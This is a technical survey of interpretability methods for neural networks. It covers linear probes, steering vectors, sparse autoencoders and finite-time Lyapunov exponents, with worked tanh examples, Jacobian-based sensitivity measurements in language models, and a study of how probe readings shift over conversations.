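# Interpreting neural networks with sensitive dynamics: alternatives to linear directions

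## Linear directions and why sensitivity can defeat them

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining its internal states. In a language model, each state is a list of several thousand numbers, and the most widely used methods treat a concept, such as truthfulness or positive sentiment, as one straight direction in the space of these lists. Researchers detect the concept by measuring how far a state lies along that direction, and strengthen it by moving the state further along it. These methods are easy to apply and often work. But every later layer transforms the state again, and those layers can turn a tiny difference between states into a different output or shrink a large difference to almost nothing. Researchers can't tell which will happen from the direction alone.

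### The linear toolkit

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input position. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, the residual stream. Every layer adds its output to that vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update for layer k as

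hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁) + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

Here Attn, the attention block, moves information between token positions. MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms each position separately, and h′ₖ is the stream just after attention's output is added. Since everything enters the stream by addition, we might reasonably hope that concepts are added to it too.

A linear probe is a classifier or regression that predicts a concept from w·h + b, a weighted sum of the coordinates of the activation vector h plus a constant. A steering vector v is used to change the model's behaviour. While the model runs, the researcher replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change. The vector v is usually the mean difference, which is the average activation over texts that show the concept minus the average over texts that lack it.

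Unlike both of these tools, a sparse autoencoder does not need anyone to name the concept in advance. It learns a dictionary D that approximates an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, h ≈ Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises large coefficients and so drives most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

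### Strong and weak forms of the hypothesis

These tools rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which people often state so loosely that it is hard to know what would count against it. In the 2024 essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished two versions. The weak form holds that networks represent some or many of the features they use as linear directions, while the strong form holds that they represent all or the vast majority of them this way. Smith judged the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative.

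Later surveys mostly agree. Barez and colleagues count the success of probes, steering and sparse autoencoders as evidence for the weak form, list several counterexamples to the strong form, and conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation that holds in some settings. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out that one clear counterexample is enough to refute the strong form but not the weak form, which covers only some features, so its defenders can always reply that the failed feature was not one of them. Lee, Canby and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset.

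The word "linear" is ambiguous. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separates the idea that features are one-dimensional from the idea that they are mathematically linear, meaning that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. A concept that needs a plane to represent it is not one-dimensional but can still be mathematically linear. Olah thinks mathematical linearity matters much more, since most existing methods would need little change to handle multidimensional features.

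### Reading, changing and using

It takes separate evidence to show that a concept can be read linearly, that it can be changed linearly, and that the network uses it linearly. A probe might read truthfulness with high accuracy even if adding the probe's weights to the activation doesn't make the model more truthful, or if the model doesn't use that direction at all when it produces an answer.

Even when features are perfectly linear, a vector that reads one feature without error can change other features when used for steering. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives each feature two vectors: a representation vector a, which the network adds to the activation when the feature is present, and a probe vector b, which reads the feature back. In a two-dimensional activation where "cat" adds (1, 0) and "happy" adds (1, 1), the probe vector (1, −1)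 reads "cat" without error, because its dot product with (1, 0) is 1 and its dot product with (1, 1) is 0. But (1, −1) equals twice (1, 0) minus (1, 1), so steering with it adds two units of "cat" and also removes one unit of "happy".

Garg and colleagues also show that reading features linearly requires more dimensions. If at most k of m features are active at once, a nonlinear decoder can recover them from a number of dimensions that grows roughly in proportion to k, while a linear decoder needs a number that grows roughly with k squared.

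Real models show the same gap between reading and changing. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and built a continuous family of directions,

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the mean difference and Σ is the covariance within each class, a record of how widely examples of the same class spread. When λ is small, the formula discounts directions in which a class spreads widely, which is good for telling classes apart. When λ is large, w becomes the mean difference. They compared steering effects at an equal side effect, measured by how far the push shifted the model's predictions on unrelated text. For truthfulness and sentiment, steering favoured directions closer to the mean difference than the best probe was, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exact optimum was much less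 stable. For sentiment an intermediate direction steered 27–56% more strongly than the mean difference, but the gain shrank or disappeared once probing and steering drew on matched texts.

Only an intervention can show whether a network uses what a probe reads. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a published truth probe for the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into sparse-autoencoder features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases. Removing an equally large set that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features. Removing these probe-only features mainly disturbed the probe's own readout.

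Steering can also succeed where a decoding method fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) concerns function vectors, which make a model carry out a task when added to its activations. Steering an instruction-tuned Llama model to give a word's first letter succeeded 96% of the time. The logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate activation, recovered the answer less than 5% of the time. The logit lens has no trained parameters, so a trained probe might have done better.

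*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, distinguishes two senses in which a probe can read a concept from a network. "Weak decodability" means that the probe works on new data of the kind it was trained on. "Strong decodability" means that the same probe, without retraining, keeps working after a deliberate change to the inputs the concept depends on. Many reported probe accuracies are evidence only of weak decodability.

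### Layers as time steps

None of this yet involves sensitivity. For that it helps to borrow from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of states that change step by step. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, write a network as

hₖ₊₁ = Fₖ(hₖ)

so that the layer number k plays the part of time and Fₖ is whatever layer k does to the state. The sequence h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on is a trajectory, here a trajectory over layers. (Text generation produces another kind, over tokens.)

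A perturbation δ is a change to the state h at some layer. When δ is very small, F(h + δ) ≈ F(h) + Jδ, where the Jacobian J is the matrix of first derivatives of F at h. The Jacobian across several layers is the product of the Jacobians of each layer. A fixed point is a state that the map F leaves unchanged, so F(h) = h. An attractor is a state, or set of states, that nearby trajectories approach as the map is repeated, and its basin is the set of all starting states whose trajectories approach it.

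These definitions assume that the same map is applied forever. A network applies a different map at each layer and then stops, perhaps after 32 layers. A fixed point of layer 10 need not be a fixed point of layer 11, and "where the trajectory ends up" can only mean where it is after the last layer. The classical Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average rate at which a tiny perturbation grows, is defined as a limit over infinitely many steps. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) note in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that this limit does not exist for a transformer, which leaves only finite-time versions.

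A basin in a neural network is a region of activation space whose points move closer together as they pass through later layers. Anyone who uses the term should state the start and end layers. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that activations from natural text sit in separate basins, in this sense, in several models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

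Sensitivity also depends heavily on direction. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) multiplied the Jacobians of all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The product had an effective rank of 6.7 in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so roughly seven input directions dominate the final response to a small push. This result applies only to very small pushes, and steering vectors are usually larger.

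### A one-dimensional example

The simplest network that shows the problem has one number per layer and applies the same rule, h → tanh(3h), at every layer. Tanh is close to a straight line near zero and levels off at 1 and −1. Here are two pairs of starting values, with the values in each pair 0.02 apart.

| Layers applied | Start 0.01 | Start −0.01 | Start 0.50 | Start 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
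| 1 | 0.0300 | −0.0300 | 0.9051 | 0.9154 |
| 2 | 0.0897 | −0.0897 | 0.9913 | 0.9918 |
| 3 | 0.2629 | −0.2629 | 0.9948 | 0.9948 |
| 4 | 0.6576 | −0.6576 | 0.9949 | 0.9949 |
| 5 | 0.9621 | −0.9621 | 0.9949 | 0.9949 |

The pair around zero ends up at about 0.96 and −0.96. The other pair is about 0.0005 apart after two layers and indistinguishable soon afterwards. The map has fixed points at 0 and at about ±0.995. Zero repels because the slope there is 3. The outer two attract, and their basins are the positive and negative numbers.

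Let the concept be the sign of h. The map never changes the sign, so a linear probe with weight 1 and threshold 0 reads the concept perfectly at every layer. A push can flip the sign, and the final output depends on it. The linear account therefore looks excellent by all three standards discussed earlier.

The effect of a fixed push depends on the starting value and on the layer where it is applied. Adding 0.02 to a start of −0.01 moves the five-layer output by about 1.92, but adding it to a start of 0.50 moves the output by less than one ten-millionth. Subtracting 0.02 from a start of 0.01 reverses the sign of the final output, but subtracting it from the same trajectory after four layers only lowers the output from about 0.962 to 0.957.

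With one dimension, there is only one direction to choose, so no better direction could help. The failure comes from assuming that a push of a given size has the same effect wherever a researcher applies it. In this case, the linear probe's value is still enough to predict what the push will do, because that value is h itself, which gives the distance from zero as well as the sign. With thousands of dimensions, the distance to the nearest boundary may depend on coordinates that the concept's direction ignores, and whether it does depends on the particular network.

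### Four things that people run together

Sensitivity has several neighbours that can produce similar-looking failures and call for different remedies.

Nonlinear encoding concerns how a concept is arranged in activation space at one layer, regardless of what later layers do with it. The standard example comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), in which Engels and colleagues found that language models place the days of the week around a circle. The tanh map has no such curvature but is still sensitive. Low probe accuracy does not establish nonlinear encoding either. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Probes for whether a disc was black or white were only 62–75% accurate. Probes for whether it belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99%, which showed that the encoding was linear and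 that the black-or-white probes had targeted the wrong concept.

Chaos is a stronger condition than sensitivity. It requires trajectories that stay within bounds while small differences between them keep growing, on average, without end. The tanh map is not chaotic, since any two positive starts eventually converge. No network of fixed depth can be chaotic in this strict sense either, but the term has an established use in the theory of very deep random networks, where signals pass from an ordered to a chaotic regime as the layer Jacobians change. *Chaos in reason* (2026) describes work in which normalisation layers, which rescale activations, keep transformers close to the border between the two regimes, with maximum exponents near zero. An average near zero still allows strong growth at particular states and in particular directions.

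Adversarial fragility is sensitivity to perturbations found by deliberate search. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for image changes too small to see that kept the predicted label the same but substantially changed the explanation, a map of the pixels that mattered. An adversary chooses the worst perturbation available, whereas the direction of a steering vector is determined by the concept it represents.

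Sensitivity and fragility are still related. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) treats large exponents as a measure of adversarial vulnerability and penalises them during training. In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, Storm, Linander and Bec (2023) found ridges of high sensitivity between the regions a network assigns to different classes. But Panahi and colleagues proved, for idealised classes with bell-curve noise, that sensitivity can also reach a local minimum on the boundary. A highly sensitive region therefore need not be one where the answer changes.

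Because there are so many candidate causes, the first step is to measure how much perturbations of a realistic size grow or shrink, between which layers, and in which directions. If the effects are roughly proportional to the perturbations, linear tools may well be enough. If they are not, the linear account should still be tested properly, with reading, changing and using checked separately, because a steering vector that fails may simply be the wrong vector. An account based on regions, curves, paths or a fitted dynamical model is worth trying only after these tests, and it should be judged against the best linear method given the same data, layers and tuning effort.

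## Measuring how strongly small changes grow

For very small perturbations, measuring growth comes down to multiplying Jacobians. The researcher picks a start layer and an end layer, runs the network on one input, and takes each layer's Jacobian at the state which that input actually produces. A tiny push δh₀ at the start then becomes

δh_L ≈ J_L ⋯ J₂J₁ δh₀ = J δh₀

at the end, where L is the number of layers in between. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent of the push is

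λ = (1/L) log(|δh_L| / |δh₀|)

with the natural logarithm. An exponent of 0.69 means that the push doubles at every layer on average. Zero means that it keeps its size, and a negative exponent means that it shrinks.

The exponent depends on the direction of the push. All pushes of one tiny length form a sphere, which J turns into an ellipsoid. The singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … of J are the factors by which the sphere's radius grows or shrinks along the ellipsoid's axes. Ostrow and colleagues define one exponent, (1/L) log sᵢ, for each singular value, so a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions has 4,096 exponents at each token position. Most papers report only the largest, which describes the direction in which a push grows most.

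The singular values must be computed after multiplying the layers' matrices together. Suppose one layer stretches the first coordinate fourfold and shrinks the second to a quarter, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a largest singular value of 4, but together they change nothing. A lemma in *MSign* (2026), a paper on unstable training, shows that the largest stretch of two layers together is at least the product of their separate largest stretches times the cosine of the angle between the output direction of the first layer's largest stretch and the direction the second layer stretches most. If these directions line up, the layers' largest exponents add; otherwise, their sum is only an upper limit for the two layers together.

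### The exponent of the tanh map

In the one-dimensional map h → tanh(3h), the Jacobian of a layer is its slope, 3(1 − tanh²(3h)). The table below shows the calculation starting from 0.01, and its last column gives the actual growth of the gap between the trajectories that start at 0.01 and −0.01.

| Layers applied | Slope of latest layer | Product of slopes | Exponent per layer | Growth of the actual gap |
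|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.997 | 3.00 | 1.10 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.976 | 8.92 | 1.09 | 8.97 |
| 3 | 2.793 | 24.9 | 1.07 | 26.3 |
| 4 | 1.703 | 42.4 | 0.94 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 0.223 | 9.47 | 0.45 | 96.2 |
| 6 | 0.037 | 0.35 | −0.17 | 99.4 |

For the same network and input, the exponent is about 1.07 over three layers, 0.45 over five and negative over six. All three values are correct. They differ because the state starts where tanh is steep and ends where it is almost flat. Someone who computed only the six-layer exponent would call this input stable, even though an input 0.02 away ends up at the opposite extreme.

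The size of the perturbation matters just as much. Over five layers, the actual gap grows about 96-fold, while the tangent estimate at 0.01 is about 9.5-fold. The growth of a finite gap is the average slope of the five-layer map between the gap's two ends. That slope is 3⁵ = 243 at zero and 9.5 at either end, and it averages 96, which cannot be determined from a derivative taken at 0.01. Over three layers, the actual growth and the tangent estimate agree to within 6%.

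So an exponent needs to come with its start layer, its end layer and the total growth, and it needs a check against pushes of the size that the researcher means to use. (Mapping what larger pushes do, including the plateaus where they have almost no effect, is a separate job.)

### Avoiding the full matrix

A real model's Jacobian is large. For 16 tokens in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, one layer's Jacobian has about 4.3 billion entries, or 17 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. There is no need to construct the full matrix, because automatic differentiation can compute the product Jv (a Jacobian-vector product) for any chosen vector v in one pass through the layers. Backpropagation similarly computes Jᵀu, the product of the transposed matrix and a vector u.

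For the exponent of one chosen direction, such as a steering vector, a single Jacobian-vector product is enough. To find the worst direction, researchers use power iteration:

1. Start with a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute u = Jv and then Jᵀu.
3. Rescale the result to length 1, call it v, and repeat.

Each round multiplies the part of v along the i-th singular direction by sᵢ², so v gradually aligns with the direction that has the largest singular value, s₁. After the last round, |Jv| estimates s₁. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026), a study of models that reapply the same computation many times, used 10 rounds with a tolerance of one part in a thousand, and 98.6% of 1,100 estimates met the convergence test.

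Ten rounds usually give a good estimate of s₁ but not always a good estimate of the direction. Suppose the second singular value is 90% of the first and v starts with equal parts of both directions. After ten rounds, v still contains about 12% as much of the second direction as of the first, though the estimate of s₁ is only about 0.1% too low. Anyone who plans to interpret the direction should run more rounds and compare the results from different random starts.

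To measure several exponents, researchers track several perturbations through the layers at once. Without correction, the perturbations would all turn towards the most amplified direction, so Benettin's method makes them perpendicular again after every step and records how much each has grown. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) applied this method with 32 perturbations to transformers that repeat one block up to 60 times.

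That experiment also corrected for a problem specific to transformers. Adding the same constant to every feature of a token doesn't change the output, because layer normalisation subtracts the mean, but the residual stream carries the constant forward indefinitely. If every perturbation that affects the output were shrinking, this one would still have an exponent of zero and would be mistaken for the leading direction. The experimenters therefore removed it at each step.

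### Trained classifiers

Storm and colleagues applied finite-time exponents to trained deep classifiers, computing the largest exponent separately for each input. Their first task had two input coordinates and a circular boundary between two classes. They trained fully connected tanh networks to at least 98% accuracy, then plotted the exponent over the input plane. Ridges of high sensitivity ran along the class boundary.

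They then trained a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to 98.88% accuracy. Exponents were small or negative in the middle of each digit's cluster and larger at its edges. The network misclassified test images with large exponents more often, and ten networks trained from different starting weights gave more uncertain predictions on them. The exponent also rose and then fell along a path of small adversarial changes that led from a 9 to a 4, which suggests the pattern holds between the training images too.

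The ridges were clearest in narrow, deep networks and faded as the layers became wider. Wide networks still separated the classes, so a network can have boundaries even when its map of exponents is flat. Language models have layers thousands of units wide, so looking for ridges may not reveal their concept boundaries, though these results come from small fully connected networks and may not carry over.

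Depth also complicates comparisons between networks. Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, used finite adversarial pushes instead of Jacobians on ResNets, a family of image classifiers. Averaged over many inputs and push sizes, the pushes grew 781-fold through ResNet18 and 847-fold through ResNet152. The exponent, which is the natural logarithm of this growth divided by the number of layers (18 and 152), is 0.37 for ResNet18 and 0.04 for ResNet152. The exponent alone makes ResNet152 look far less sensitive, even though pushes grow slightly more through it in total. Storm and colleagues found the same effect on their ridges, where total growth levelled off as they added layers.

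### Language models

*Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to apply the idea to language models. Its quasi-Lyapunov exponent is essentially the finite-time exponent between two chosen layers.

They measured something narrower than the definition. Using a 40-layer Qwen model and the input "Cats are animals", they changed one coordinate of one token's activation at layers 10, 20, 30 and 39, by 0.01 in one test and by 1% of its value in another. They then compared the size of this change with the resulting change in each output coordinate of the next layer. Output coordinates that changed by more than the original change counted as divergent, and the rest as convergent. Most coordinates were convergent in the shallower layers and divergent in the deeper ones.

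This coordinate-by-coordinate count is a poor measure of how much the whole perturbation grows. If a push changed each of the model's 5,120 coordinates by a tenth of the push's size, the method would label all of them convergent, even though the whole perturbation would have grown about sevenfold. The depth pattern also comes from only one sentence and two chosen coordinates, so it is at most weak evidence.

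Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, ran a much better-controlled experiment on Pythia, a family of small language models with released checkpoints from throughout training. The experiment covered eleven checkpoints of the 70-million-parameter model (6 layers) and six of the 160-million-parameter model (12 layers). Farid used power iteration on eight 16-token prompts to find the largest singular value of each layer and of the whole stack. In the table, the growth of the residual stream's norm is subtracted from the per-layer exponents but not from the whole-stack exponents.

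| Quantity | 70M, untrained | 70M, trained | 160M, untrained | 160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean exponent of single layers | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Exponent per layer of whole stack | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Coherence κ | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

The coherence κ is the logarithm of the whole stack's largest stretch divided by the sum of the logarithms of each layer's largest stretch. It equals 1 when each layer's most stretched output direction matches the next layer's most sensitive input direction. Training made individual layers stretch changes much more, but their sensitive directions lined up less, and the whole stack's largest stretch changed little. In the smaller model, the whole-stack exponent settled after less than 3% of training, while individual layers were still becoming more sensitive at the last checkpoint.

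Measuring one layer at a time would therefore have badly overestimated how much a perturbation grows by the output. The two trained models also show the same pattern as the ResNets. Their whole-stack exponents differ by a factor of about two, but in both models the most amplified perturbation grows roughly a thousandfold in total. These are small models with short contexts, so the same numbers may not hold at larger scale.

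Fernando and Guitchounts worked at a larger scale and computed the full set of singular values, not just the largest. They summarise the spectrum by its effective rank,

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), with pᵢ = sᵢ² / Σ sⱼ²

which equals the number of dimensions if J stretches all directions equally and 1 if a single direction dominates. The value of about 7 for Llama 3.1 8B has company: Gemma 4 E4B came out at 5.9 over its 42 layers. For OLMo 3 7B, which has public checkpoints, the effective rank was about 326 before training and 42 after it. Training, not the architecture, produced most of the narrowing.

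Eigenvalues are the wrong tool for measuring this growth. They describe how much a matrix rescales the directions it doesn't turn, and the matrix can amplify other perturbations even when all its eigenvalues are below 1. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, but it turns the perturbation (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), which is about 20 times as large as the eigenvalues suggest. Matrices that can amplify perturbations more than their eigenvalues suggest are called non-normal. Fernando and Guitchounts found that the layer Jacobians in Llama were strongly non-normal in early layers and closer to normal in deeper ones. When they removed the non-normal part of every layer's Jacobian and kept the eigenvalues, the effective rank of the Jacobians' product rose from 7.1 to 45.4.

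The main weakness of this study is that its Jacobians leave out the other tokens in the context. Each was computed by passing the last token's activation through a copy of the layer as though it were the only token in the text. The token therefore cannot shift its attention elsewhere, which removes one of the most obvious routes to sensitivity. Farid's Jacobians cover all 16 tokens of the context. The two studies also differ on when misalignment between layers arises. Fernando and Guitchounts found that, even before training, the 64 leading output directions of one layer overlapped with the next layer's leading input directions no more than expected by chance, whereas Farid's κ started fairly high and fell during training. The measures are different enough that both results may be right, since the Jacobians of an untrained network are close to the identity and their "leading" directions barely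 stand out from the others.

*Chaos in reason* computed exact Jacobians separately for each component of a layer to find which ones expand perturbations. Attention and the feed-forward network expanded them, while normalisation and the residual connection limited their growth.

### Choices that change the answer

The residual stream usually gets longer with depth, and a raw exponent counts that as sensitivity. Li and colleagues found that its norm grew by a factor of about 1.32 per layer up to layer 9 and 1.08 per layer from there to layer 38, or about ninefold over the second stretch. A push that also grew ninefold would have a positive exponent, but it would make up the same fraction of the state as before. Since the next layer normalises the state before using it, the push would have gained no influence. Farid's correction is

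λ_rel = log s₁ − log(|hₖ₊₁| / |hₖ|)

for each layer k. The correction has a blind spot of its own. A few coordinates in a transformer can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and if one of them jumps, the norm jumps too and the layer looks as if it contracts everything. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* offers an alternative, which is to rotate the state by a small angle without changing its mean or norm and then track the distance. Reporting both raw and corrected values is cheap.

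The choice of direction can matter even more. Suppose that, in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, seven singular values equal s and the rest are zero. A push in the most sensitive direction grows by a factor of s, but a random push typically grows by a factor of s√(7/4096), about 24 times less. Neither figure is much use for predicting how a push along a steering vector will grow. To measure that growth, the researcher should push along the vector itself, or along differences between activations from real texts, and compare the results with random pushes of the same length.

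Growth along a useful direction should also have a consistent effect across contexts. Ostrow and colleagues measure this with context coherence. In essence, they apply the same push in many contexts, average the resulting changes as vectors, and divide the length of that average by the average length of the changes. The ratio is near 1 when the effects point the same way in every context, and near 0 when they point in different directions and cancel. If it is near 0, one fixed direction is a poor way to control the model, however strong the effect is in each context.

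Averaging Jacobians before taking singular values can also hide sensitivity through cancellation. If a network stretches a direction by 5 in one context and by −5 in another, the average Jacobian is zero along that direction, although the network is sensitive in both contexts. In four open language models, Ostrow and colleagues found that the singular values of the averaged Jacobian differed visibly from those of individual Jacobians. Fernando and Guitchounts computed eigenvalues from averaged Jacobians, so their eigenvalue results deserve more caution than their per-input singular values.

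Averaging the exponents afterwards is safer but can still hide the inputs of interest, as Storm and colleagues point out. If 99 inputs leave the size of a small change the same and one amplifies it a thousandfold, the average exponent corresponds to growth of 7%. The upper percentiles, and the inputs behind them, are usually more useful than the mean.

Numerical precision limits how small a test push can be. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports relative rounding errors of up to 0.0039 in BF16 and 0.00049 in FP16, the two common 16-bit formats, for a single operation. In BF16, adding 0.01 to a coordinate of 10 does nothing, because the result rounds back to 10. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) describe three regimes in language models as the push grows: first the push vanishes, then rounding errors dominate the response, and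 finally the push's real effect dominates. Only the third regime is informative about the function the network has learned.

The practical damage from rounding is less clear. Islam and colleagues report an avalanche in the early layers, where a tiny error either grows rapidly or dies out. *TTrace* (2025), a paper on error checking in distributed training, tested BF16 transformers with up to 128 layers and found that rounding errors stayed within a small multiple of the format's precision. These findings may be compatible if rounding errors point in roughly random directions and mostly miss the few directions that the network amplifies, with exceptions on particular inputs.

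The remedy is to compute Jacobian products in 32-bit precision, as Farid did, and to confirm that the code reproduces the model's ordinary activations. Jacobian products don't use a step size, so the rounding floor on finite pushes does not apply to them. The next step is to try finite pushes whose sizes span several orders of magnitude. Where the growth factor stays constant across those sizes, the derivative describes the growth well. In the looped transformers, rotations of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 radians all gave the same rate, and Kent's ratios were fairly stable over a thousandfold range of push sizes. For the tanh map over five layers, the growth factor would change with push size.

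### A positive exponent is not chaos

Li and colleagues concluded that language models are chaotic systems, but neither the exponents nor their experiment with small activations establishes this. The tanh map, which is not chaotic, has an exponent of 1.07 over three layers. In the experiment, they set the smallest 5% of activations to zero at every layer, which cut accuracy on a Chinese multiple-choice benchmark by more than 20%. Accuracy therefore depends on the small activations, but because the intervention changes the activations again at each layer, the result doesn't show that one small initial difference grows.

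Part of the confusion comes from the theory of random networks, where "chaotic" has a precise meaning. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (Lesser and Chowdhury, 2026) studies these networks in the limit of infinitely wide layers. In that limit, two nearby inputs separate exponentially with depth if the variance of the weights times the average squared slope of the activation function is above 1, and converge if it is below 1. This criterion applies to a whole class of networks before training, whereas a finite exponent describes one trained network on one input between two chosen layers. "The worst push grows a thousandfold over these 12 layers" is therefore a better description of a finite exponent than "chaotic". *Chaos in reason* argues for chaos mainly from trajectories over generated tokens, which raise separate questions.

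Linear methods can work even when the exponent is large. Applied over ten layers, the map h → 2h multiplies every push by 1,024, yet a steering vector would work perfectly on it because doubling the push always doubles the effect. Linear methods become unreliable when the Jacobian changes between inputs or over the length of a single push.

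## Testing whether a linear direction is enough

A linear direction may still capture a concept when the exponent is high, so researchers need to test the direction itself. Five tests take little work. Researchers can use the direction to read the concept from held-out examples, repeat the reading in new contexts, check whether the example differences used to build a steering vector point the same way, vary the steering strength, and compare the vector with random or orthogonal ones. A direction can fail any of these tests for reasons unrelated to curved concepts or sensitive layers, so researchers should check why it failed before building a more complicated method.

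### Reading held-out examples

To test whether a linear direction is enough to read a concept, a researcher trains a linear probe on labelled activations and scores it on held-out examples. The training score is useless because, in the 4,096 dimensions of a model such as Llama 2 7B, a linear probe can separate 1,000 points almost perfectly even if they are labelled at random. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, fitted a linear classifier to 1,000 activations from each of 36 behaviours and then plotted those same activations. The classes were fully separated even for a behaviour that hardly responded to steering, but shuffled labels could have produced the same separation.

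A linear direction is probably not enough when a linear probe has poor held-out accuracy and a small nonlinear probe, trained on the same activations and labels with the same tuning effort, does clearly better. If both do badly, the more likely causes are too few examples, noisy labels, a layer where the concept has not formed yet, or a badly chosen concept, as with the black-or-white probes for Othello. The held-out examples should differ from the training examples by more than a word or two, because otherwise the probe may succeed by recognising a template.

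### Why linear probes often work

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) gives an architectural reason to expect linear probes to do well, which starts from a transformer's linear parts. Layers add their outputs to the residual stream, attention carries information between positions through fixed matrices, and the output layer computes each token's score (its logit) as a dot product with the final state. Suppose one of these maps reads a feature from the state h as w·h. Two states whose difference is perpendicular to w give the same reading, so the map can use only the information about the feature that lies along w. Since w comes from the model's parameters, it is the same in every context.

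The argument is sound, but it assumes much of what it is meant to explain. The theorem covers features that a linear map can decode, but it doesn't show that truthfulness or sentiment is one of them. Feed-forward networks and attention patterns are nonlinear and can combine many dot products into a quantity that no single dot product can compute. A feature at layer 10 of 32 only has to be usable by the 22 nonlinear layers that follow. The need for features to be linearly decodable is strongest at the end of the network.

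Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. On the same hidden states, that network was right about 95% of the time and a linear probe about 20%. In some training runs, the transformer arranged the numbers in a circle instead, and the linear probe succeeded too. So a transformer can hold an answer in a form that a linear probe mostly misses, at least when no later layer requires a linear form. But this was a toy network with a deliberately altered output layer, and ordinary language models keep the linear one.

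In a real language model, linear readings work well across different wordings. In Llama 3 8B, Saurez and colleagues compared the activation for a class name, such as "France", with average activations for indirect descriptions, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". The name aligned better with descriptions of its own class than with those of other classes in 91.5% of attention heads for countries, 97.6% for animals and 89.6% for emotions. They also cite a 2025 evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues in which sparse-autoencoder features did not consistently outperform simple linear baselines at probing.

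### Carrying a probe into new contexts

A probe with excellent held-out accuracy can still fail when the surrounding text changes. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this in Gemma 3 27B, a Google chat model, using yes/no questions. They presented each question with both possible answers and recorded the activation at the answer token, so they could examine false answers as well as true ones. They then trained a logistic regression to separate factual from non-factual answers to generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Their margin score adds up, over all questions,

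score(factual answer) − score(non-factual answer)

and a negative margin means that the probe mostly ranks the false answers higher.

The first probe failed easily. Its margin on held-out science questions became negative after the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included two reversed answers. The probe may have learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which in ordinary chat is also the true one. So Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data to find a direction that tracks the facts whether or not the answers are reversed.

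They tested this sturdier probe by replaying two conversations. One was a published exchange about the model's consciousness. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same throughout. For questions about the topic of the conversation it became negative in both cases. The accuracy of the model's own answers shifted in a similar way:

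| Questions | Empty context | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not applicable |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not applicable | 0% |

Flips also appeared when Gemma generated its own side of the consciousness conversation. In a scripted argument between two models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much weaker effects. When a final turn asked the model to criticise its earlier claims about chakras, the margin recovered substantially but did not become positive. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma flipped somewhat less than the 27-billion-parameter version, and the 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed.

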